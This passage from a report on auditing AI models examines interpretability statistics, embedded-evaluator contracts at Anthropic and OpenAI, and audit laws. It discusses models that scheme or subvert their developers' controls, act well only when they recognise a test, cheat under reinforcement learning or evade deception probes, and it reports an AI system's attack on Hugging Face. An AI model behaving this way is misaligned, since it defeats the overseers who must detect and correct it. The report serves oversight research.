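If ten features really respond to tests and the threshold catches 80% of them, the auditor gets about eight real findings and 100 false ones, so any given finding has only about a 7% chance of being real. The auditor can learn almost nothing from the number of findings, so the report depends on which ones the auditor pursues. A few of the 100 false findings will probably have labels such as "hidden motives" or "evaluation", and others will have labels such as "punctuation" or "recipes". An auditor who suspects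 concealment can build a worrying account from the first group, while one who doesn't can dismiss the whole list as noise.

A stricter threshold reduces false findings. If the auditor divides the 1% by the number of tests, the threshold for each feature becomes one in a million, and the chance of even one false finding is at most 1%. But the auditor will then miss real features whose effects are weak. Testing the findings again on fresh data is often a better compromise. With the same 1% threshold, about one of the 100 false findings and six of the eight real ones would pass the second test.

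Testing on fresh data removes only errors due to chance. If the safety tests are longer than the ordinary conversations, a feature that tracks length will pass every time. The fresh data should therefore differ from the original in length, subject and style, so that fewer accidental differences carry over.

Auditors also make choices that a list of features doesn't record. An auditor who can choose among five layers, four sets of prompts and three ways of measuring the effect can run 60 versions of one analysis. If each version has a 5% chance of a false finding and the versions are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is about 95%. In practice the versions overlap and the chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the successful version can't tell how many others the auditor tried. Reporting only that version is a form of opinion shopping, and a single team can do it without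 noticing.

Nobody has tested whether interpretability auditors use this freedom to please their clients, so the link to incentives is an inference. It seems likely, though, given that accountants who only imagined working for a company were more willing to approve its accounting where the rules were unclear. An auditor who hopes for another contract might run every available check on a worrying finding but accept a reassuring one without further checks. The report could then favour the developer even if every statement in it were accurate.

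Incentives can also produce false alarms. A research group gets more attention for discovering a hidden goal than for finding nothing, and a company that sells interpretability software benefits from findings that make its software seem necessary. These motives would remain even if someone other than the developer paid for the audit. Requiring the same checks for every finding, whether reassuring or alarming, would limit the effect of incentives in both directions.

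### What a report must contain for others to check it

These failures suggest what an audit report should include. Most of the items also depend on what the developer allows.

| Item in the report | What it lets a reader check | What the developer must permit |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the test for it, fixed in advance | Whether the auditor changed the question to suit the results | A dated plan that neither side can alter without a record |
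| Every method, layer and prompt set tried | How many chances the auditor had to find something | Disclosure of failed analyses as well as successful ones |
| The same analysis on a random network | Whether the finding depends on anything the model learned | Running copies with random weights, or access to activations for cheaper substitutes |
| The results of simple methods | Whether the complicated tool added anything | Access to activations for linear probes; ordinary prompting needs no more than black-box access |
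| Tests on data the auditor had set aside | Whether the finding holds beyond the examples that suggested it | Continued access after the first results |
| Null results | What the auditor looked for and did not find | Publication whatever the outcome |
| Limits of access | What the audit could have missed | Naming the model version, the time allowed and any refused requests |
| Confidence in each finding | How much weight to give it | Publication of the auditor's own estimate, unedited |

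An auditor looking for an unknown goal can't specify it in advance, but can divide the work into two stages. In the first, the auditor freely searches half of the prompts for leads. Before opening the other half for the second stage, the auditor writes down the few leads worth testing, the result expected for each, and what would count against it. The auditor should report which findings come only from the first stage. The developer has to allow access after the first results, because a contract that ends when the auditor first finds something would leave only untested leads to report.

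The random-network check is the most unusual request, but it poses little risk to trade secrets because a copy with random weights reveals the model's design and nothing it learned in training. If the developer still refuses, the auditor can shuffle the labels on the examples or apply a random rotation to the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such checks need no retraining and can take no more compute than one run of the model. They test somewhat different things, so the report should say which the auditor used.

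A random network can't serve as a baseline for experiments that remove a feature and observe the model's behaviour, because it can't write a sensible sentence. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a feature stops the behaviour, whether adding it produces the behaviour, and whether other behaviour stays the same. As with steering, the auditor has to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. To run these experiments, the auditor needs permission to alter the model's activations as well as read them.

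Auditors who report a null result should also report how often their team, with the same tools and time, found planted flaws in comparable models. If they give their findings probabilities, such as a 70% chance of being right, others can check over many audits how accurate those probabilities were, which they can't do with phrases like "some evidence".

Some audit material may be too sensitive to publish. A prompt that reliably makes a model misbehave could help attackers, and a full list of methods might show a developer how to prepare for the next audit. The auditor can give the complete record to a trusted reviewer and publish a summary that states what it omits. The reviewer needs permission to see the code and rerun at least part of it.

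A full set of checks takes substantial resources, as Barez and colleagues concede about their own recommendations, and some auditors have had less than a week with a model. An auditor with so little time should test fewer claims and test them properly. Logging the methods tried and stating the limits of access take almost no time, so a short deadline is a poor reason to omit either.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge the objection that fixed standards could hold back a young field, and propose minimal guidelines that researchers keep revising. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which reran the code from interpretability research by AI agents, gives an example. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported an explanation, although it had measured the proposed circuit's performance at −4.2%. Consistency checks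 failed 27.3% of the time on average. An auditor could fill in every row of the table and make the same mistake, so the reviewer also has to compare each conclusion with the numbers behind it.

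## Case reports: the terms on which AI developers let auditors in, 2025–2026

An auditor can run only the checks that its agreement with the developer allows. Outsiders seldom saw such agreements before autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators, known in the field as embedded evaluators, would work inside their companies. Some of these evaluators published their terms. Their work has barely begun, so for now the terms are better evidence than the results.

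### Tests of nearly finished models

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. But early checkpoints are of limited use to an auditor who has little time to test them. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's concern about how little time it had with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

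*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with external testers. Testers could publish their work for research purposes, but only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. The contract treated unreleased models, their outputs, the tester's own work and the contract's terms as confidential, so a tester who found the terms too restrictive needed OpenAI's permission to disclose them to readers. A less restrictive excerpt let researchers publish noncommercial results from model versions that OpenAI had already released, and it ended most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

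OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and pointed to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular had published after such reviews. It offered to pay every tester, in money or free use of its models, whatever the result, though some declined. This removes the problem in the credit-rating model, where an agency earns nothing for a bad rating, but a tester may still hope for another contract.

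For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public report after the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models are released, so it can assess models that a company uses but doesn't sell.

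Demand for deeper access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

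### Accenture inside Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will try to provoke misbehaviour, assess whether models follow their developers' intentions, and test safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff.

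Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The money is for building capacity, so the figure doesn't indicate the price of an audit.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Its openness about the funding is useful, but the experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that readers can correct for the funding's influence.

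Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint services for companies adopting Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding would damage a product that Accenture's own consultants recommend and install. Arthur Andersen earned its Enron consulting income from the company it audited, whereas Accenture can profit from Claude through work for other companies. A rule against selling consulting to the audited developer would therefore miss much of the conflict.

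Accenture also has reasons to do honest work. Many of its clients have no stake in Anthropic's reputation, and it would risk their trust by hiding a flaw. Its consultants need to know about problems before their clients discover them. Accenture isn't tied to one developer either. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a similar partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days before the one with Anthropic. But these reasons apply to Accenture as a whole, and the people at Faculty who sign the reports may depend far more on this one client.

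### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four assessors a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | The public, in two reports, after any redactions |
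| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly during training | Goodfire's own software for analysing model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, after any redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | The public for released models, and a board committee for everything |

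Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score on a task, so it can teach a model to cheat. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.

OpenAI chose all four organisations, though Mowshowitz, who is critical of the pilot, considers them credible. OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These are sensible grounds, but a developer could also use them to exclude someone whose earlier findings it disliked. The auditor could make this harder to hide by publishing how many people the developer rejected and on what grounds.

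Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and desks. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation must stay out of the evaluation.

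Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, which gives Transluce a reason to keep the relationship friendly until then. Apollo's policy also exposes it to losing fees, but charging for its work makes it less dependent on donors. Neither policy would change who picks the auditor, and the evidence from Gujarat and from factory inspections suggests that this is at least as important.

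### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. The pilot divides this into four claims, each of which Apollo might find to be false:

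1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had proposed a stronger version of the second claim, which required strong tests to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. A model that behaves well only because it recognises tests would satisfy the pilot's wording but not Apollo's.

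The third claim is easy to disprove with one transcript but very hard to prove. Suppose that Apollo reads a random sample of *n* internal conversations and finds no attempt at subversion. If it would recognise a fraction *d* of attempts on reading them, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

3/(*n* × *d*).

With 30,000 conversations and perfect recognition, the limit is 0.01%, which would allow up to 1,000 attempts in ten million conversations. If Apollo recognises only half of such attempts, the limit doubles to 0.02%. The value of *d* depends on the fourth claim, so an auditor with little evidence that subversive reasoning would be detectable can't conclude much from having seen none.

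OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and access to researchers for the first stage of the work. Apollo thinks this access is too limited. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive conclusion.

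If Meinke is right, Apollo could disprove the first claim but not prove it, because some other part of training might have encouraged subversion. A narrow finding could still be useful if Apollo words it narrowly, but a buyer may remember only that outside experts looked for subversion and found none.

Apollo could make this complaint publicly because the agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Under the 2025 contract terms, such an explanation could have disclosed confidential information. Apollo's willingness to criticise a developer that controls its access is some evidence of independence. It is weaker evidence than reporting a flaw would be, because a complaint about access harms the developer less and protects the auditor's reputation if the auditor later misses something.

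### What employees can tell an auditor

Under its agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the finding independently. This would cover an engineer's casual remark that the team skipped a test or ignored an alarm. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

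The rule has a legitimate purpose. Engineers can be mistaken or speak about work they know second-hand, and an auditor shouldn't present a casual remark as the company's position. A formal attestation also puts the company's name behind a statement, so the company would be more embarrassed if it turned out to be false.

OpenAI can choose which of its employees' statements to confirm. Suppose that employees give Apollo five reassuring facts and five worrying ones, none of which it can check elsewhere, and OpenAI confirms all the reassuring facts but only two of the worrying ones. The report will contain those seven facts and a note that OpenAI refused to confirm three others. Readers will know that something is missing, but not whether it matters. Apollo can reduce the damage by looking for the facts that employees mention in a log or a training record, but only if it has access to that record.

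Employees may also say less to auditors if the company knows they are talking. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak freely to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

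Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees show auditors their blind spots. This agrees with Maurice Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for turning what they learn informally into official statements.

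An auditor that relies on a few approved contacts can also lose them. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who had worked on safety. NPR doesn't link the dismissals to his contact with evaluators, but whatever the reason, a replacement would have to learn what he knew. Korbak has since described Altman's promise of employee-like access as "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly.

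OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said that assessors receive "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models", chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. OpenAI also points out that there are no standards for embedded evaluation, and it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although it goes beyond what outside evaluators have usually received. Mowshowitz welcomes a voluntary program with credible partners but says that it falls short of Altman's pledge, even if it satisfies the separate White House accord that OpenAI cites.

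Altman's promise and Ahmad's defence describe different kinds of audit. An auditor can list the records it needs, and do without Slack, if its question is fixed in advance. It needs freedom to browse the developer's records when its job includes finding problems nobody has thought to ask about. Looking for a concealed goal requires some of this freedom, because a developer that doesn't know about the goal can't know which records would reveal it.

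### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would carry information to rivals.

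These accounts come from unnamed people and describe talks that were still going on. They don't show that either company wanted to suppress unfavourable findings. A third person told Reuters that information a company regards as vital intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an unusual training method might be both a commercial advantage and the reason a model learned to deceive. A developer could then ask in good faith for an auditor to remove the explanation, which would leave readers unable to judge the finding.

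One proposal was to have the developer's employees observe embedded audit teams. An observer could answer questions and stop secrets from leaking. But few employees would speak frankly in front of an observer, who would also learn which prompts, features and transcripts interested the auditor. The developer might then prepare explanations or change the model before the auditor finished.

Another proposal, meant to protect trade secrets, would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large auditor could comply by keeping separate teams if the rule applies to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make them much more dependent on each client. By the earlier reputation calculation, an auditor with only one client gains nothing financially from honesty, so the rule could weaken its reasons to report a flaw.

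OpenAI's November terms partly met the evaluators' position. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also use AEF-1, a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to publish which access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

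Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The restrictions are stricter for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so the public may learn least from Transluce about the models most relevant to the pilot. Apollo's second report should cover internal use, which partly fills the gap. The board committee will see Transluce's findings, much as a financial supervisor sees a bank's confidential test results. Unlike the committee, however, a supervisor is independent of the bank's owners and can legally require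 the bank to fix problems.

Developers also want time to fix problems before auditors publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period. The delay makes sense if an attacker could use the finding. But the contract needs a publication deadline, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

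### Goodfire: an audit or a service?

Goodfire's part of the pilot is the closest to an interpretability audit. According to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's software to examine models' internal workings, mainly to monitor and debug training and improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

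An auditor reports to people outside the company on a question whose answer the company may not welcome. If Apollo found one attempt at subversion during internal use, its report would contradict OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work contains no comparable claim. If Goodfire found a worrying feature and OpenAI's researchers removed it, the project would have achieved its purpose even if no outsider heard about it.

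This kind of service may do more for safety than an audit, because researchers who learn about a problem during training can still change the training. They also know enough about the model to challenge a doubtful label. Publishing the lessons could help other developers, and Goodfire gets to test its methods on very large models that few outsiders can study.

The service becomes a problem if readers mistake it for clearance, or if Goodfire later audits a model that it helped to fix. Suppose that Goodfire builds a probe for deception and OpenAI's researchers try 100 changes to the training. Twenty changes remove the deception, another 30 alter the activations so that the probe no longer detects it, and the rest do nothing. If the researchers trust the probe, 50 changes will look successful, but only 40% of those will have removed the deception. If Goodfire then audited the model with the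 same probe, it would be judging its own repair with a tool that had helped to select that repair. Another auditor, with a probe that the researchers had never used, would be in a better position to judge it.

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable in another way. The possibility of a sale can influence an auditor even if the auditor earns nothing from the audit. This incentive depends on how much more the developer would pay than the auditor's owners could get otherwise, and on how likely the sale is. If OpenAI's offer were worth $1 billion more to Goodfire's owners than their best alternative, a 2% chance of OpenAI renewing it would be worth $20 million to them.

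These figures are only an illustration. Goodfire's reported refusal to sell counts in its favour, since owners determined to please a buyer would probably have sold. But its staff and investors may still see OpenAI as a possible future buyer. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually means a minimum wait before someone leaves one side to work for the other. A wait that applied only to individuals wouldn't prevent a developer from buying the firm. A commissioner could require both sides to disclose any talks about a sale or investment and to rule out a deal for a fixed time after the report.

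OpenAI could turn part of Goodfire's project into an audit without ending the service. It could choose a finished model that Goodfire hadn't helped to debug, agree in advance on a claim and how to test it, and let Goodfire publish the outcome even if it found nothing. Otherwise, a system card should describe the work as help with development.

### Shared staff and shared donors

Auditors may have ties to developers that don't appear in any single contract. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces funding and career ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that wrote an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be meaningfully independent. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up many of the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.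 Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with its donations and has spent heavily on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity.

Some evaluators are connected to AI developers or to each other through individuals. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Matching findings from METR and Transluce might therefore be less independent than they looked, although this one connection is weak evidence of that.

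Bak-Coleman compares the situation to oil investors funding a charity that sets up groups to inspect BP and Shell. Few people would consider those inspectors independent just because the money came through a nonprofit. The comparison is persuasive about public trust but less clear about which way any bias would run. A donor with shares in Anthropic might benefit from a reassuring audit, but one who fears human extinction might prefer to fund people who expect to find danger. Former employees might protect their old colleagues, or they might have left because they disagreed with them.

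The evaluators have some safeguards against conflicts of interest. Apollo's norms rule out direct grants and staff with a financial interest, but not money that reaches it through a charity whose donors include wealthy AI investors. METR asks itself to record its staff's conflicts in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the record would trust the assessment materially less. This test is demanding, but METR applies it to itself, and such judgements can be wrong, as they were when the forensic experts misjudged which of their colleagues were biased. The test also concerns the staff who work on an assessment, whereas much of Bak-Coleman's criticism concerns the organisation's funders.

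Bak-Coleman gives no evidence that these ties have changed a finding, and says the argument is more about how the system is built and looks to the public than about anyone's intentions. Researchers could test for an effect by giving auditors with different funders the same models, some with planted flaws. Auditors who favoured developers would miss more flaws, and those who expected disaster would raise more false alarms. However, there are few qualified auditors, so one good or bad analyst could account for much of the difference.

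### Whether developers act on the findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

OpenAI has published one fairly detailed example of acting on outside advice. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. But OpenAI chose which example to publish, and the advice was about improving a test, which is easier to accept than advice to delay a release.

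A finding can also have an effect through public reaction. In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Some people in the field called for new regulation. The assessment is a counterexample to the suspicion that developers allow only reassuring reports to be published.

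It is often hard to tell whether an audit caused a change. A developer that adds a safeguard after an audit may have planned to do so anyway, and if it changes nothing, the auditor may have found nothing serious. A contract could make the audit's effect easier to judge by requiring the developer to answer each recommendation in writing before its next release decision, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and by letting the auditor publish the answers.

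### Reports that nobody sees

All of these cases come from organisations that reached an agreement and were free to talk about it. Nobody knows how many auditors rejected a developer's terms, or signed contracts that barred them from disclosing that they had done any work. Auditors may also avoid requesting access they expect a developer to refuse, so even a complete list of refused requests would understate the limits on their access.

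Unpublished reports can badly distort estimates of how often audits find serious flaws, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose developers commission 20 audits, five of which find a serious flaw, and three of those five are never published. Readers will see 17 reports, two of which describe a serious flaw, and will put the rate at about 12% instead of 25%.

OpenAI and the assessors announced the audit in November, before its outcome was known, which makes a missing report easier to notice. Apollo has promised two reports on its four months of work, so readers will know to ask why if neither has appeared long after the pilot ends.

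## Laws and standards: who may audit, who pays and what is published

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under private agreements, which the companies can decline to renew. A law or shared standard could set terms for every developer. Legislators and officials produced several such texts in 2025 and 2026. These mostly focus on ensuring that audits take place, and leave the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

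| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Provisions on outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In force for companies that sign it | Qualified independent evaluators, with access that can include model internals; two exemptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | An independent audit every year, with rules on access, retention and publication |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Working groups to write standards; a compulsory register of auditors |
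| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A study of how to license auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House of Representatives | An independent compliance audit every year; a summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with six signatories | Each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October; Anthropic is revising it | Evaluators would need no licence |

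### Model internals in the EU's Code

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice or by other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, accessing models or recalling them.

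The Code's safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. The evaluators need academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them adequate access, such as to activations, gradients, the raw scores behind the model's choice of words, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures.

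An auditor with all of that access could train probes and sparse autoencoders, but would also need permission to change the activations for steering and activation patching. The listed items are examples of adequate access, so a developer can argue that a particular audit needs less. The developer would often be right if the audit tests whether a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, because the model's outputs show whether it can.

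An auditor looking for a concealed goal could cite the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to request more than black-box access. The Code commits signatories to the principle that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. A developer could reply that the automated auditor in AuditBench did best with black-box tools. This dispute could outlast the audit, so an auditor should settle access in the contract rather than rely on the Code's wording.

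The Code also exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is already proven about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Such comparisons are weak evidence against a hidden goal, because two models can behave alike in tests for different reasons. The second exemption could reward developers for offering bad terms. If a developer offers four days of access and demands control over the report, good auditors will refuse, and the developer can then report that it found nobody. A regulator could guard against this by asking to see the terms offered and the auditors' reasons for declining.

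### Compliance audits in American law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under the law, AI companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

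Illinois went further in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 315 requires developers of the most capable models to obtain an independent audit every year, and regulates access, record-keeping and publication. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year. The coalition supports such laws and offered input on the Illinois bill's wording.

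The FRONTIER Act would create a similar duty across the United States. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it, and have their compliance audited every year. According to PolicyRisk, the first audit would begin within a year of the law's enactment, or within 90 days of a company becoming large enough to qualify. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted report. The deadline does not determine how much the developer can redact.

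A compliance audit has a narrower scope than an interpretability audit. If a developer promises in its framework to "run an evaluation for deceptive behaviour before each release", an auditor can confirm from the records that it did, without learning whether the model deceives anyone. A developer could also make compliance easier by promising less. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by requiring the framework to meet minimum requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

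In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), does address deceptive models elsewhere. Under the bill, a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring is a "critical safety incident" if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. If an auditor steered a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, and the model then attempted sabotage, the finding would probably not count as an incident. This exclusion spares developers from reporting every successful stress test, but it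 also leaves out much of the evidence that interpretability auditors are likely to produce, so that evidence would have to go in the audit report.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists it as pending. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

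### An auditor by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

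The fourth layer would help an auditor whose findings management dislikes, because the directors would hear those findings directly. The third layer covers the company's controls, so an auditor could satisfy it in very different ways. One might confirm that a monitor is running and that staff respond to its alerts, while another might use the model's activations to look for suspicious reasoning the monitor missed.

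The voluntary safety accord that Trump signed with AI CEOs created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but had not named any members.

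In December the White House added dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each company also agreed to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

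Under these dates, a company may sign a contract with an auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to apply. If the contract fixes the scope in December, the company can write standards in January that fit what the auditor has already agreed to examine. A contract that lets the auditor revise the scope once the standards exist would avoid this problem.

In November, Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, raised the broader objection that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess the companies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. That is a reason to question the remedy, but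 the published accord, which is two pages long including a page of signatures, does leave these points undefined.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another technology auditor, makes the related argument that rules would protect auditors who work properly from competitors who undercut them. This argument also serves the writer's trade, but the market for payment-card scans gives it some support.

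### Licences and registers

According to the Transparency Coalition, California's AB 1405 allows only registered people and companies to offer or conduct AI audits, and SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

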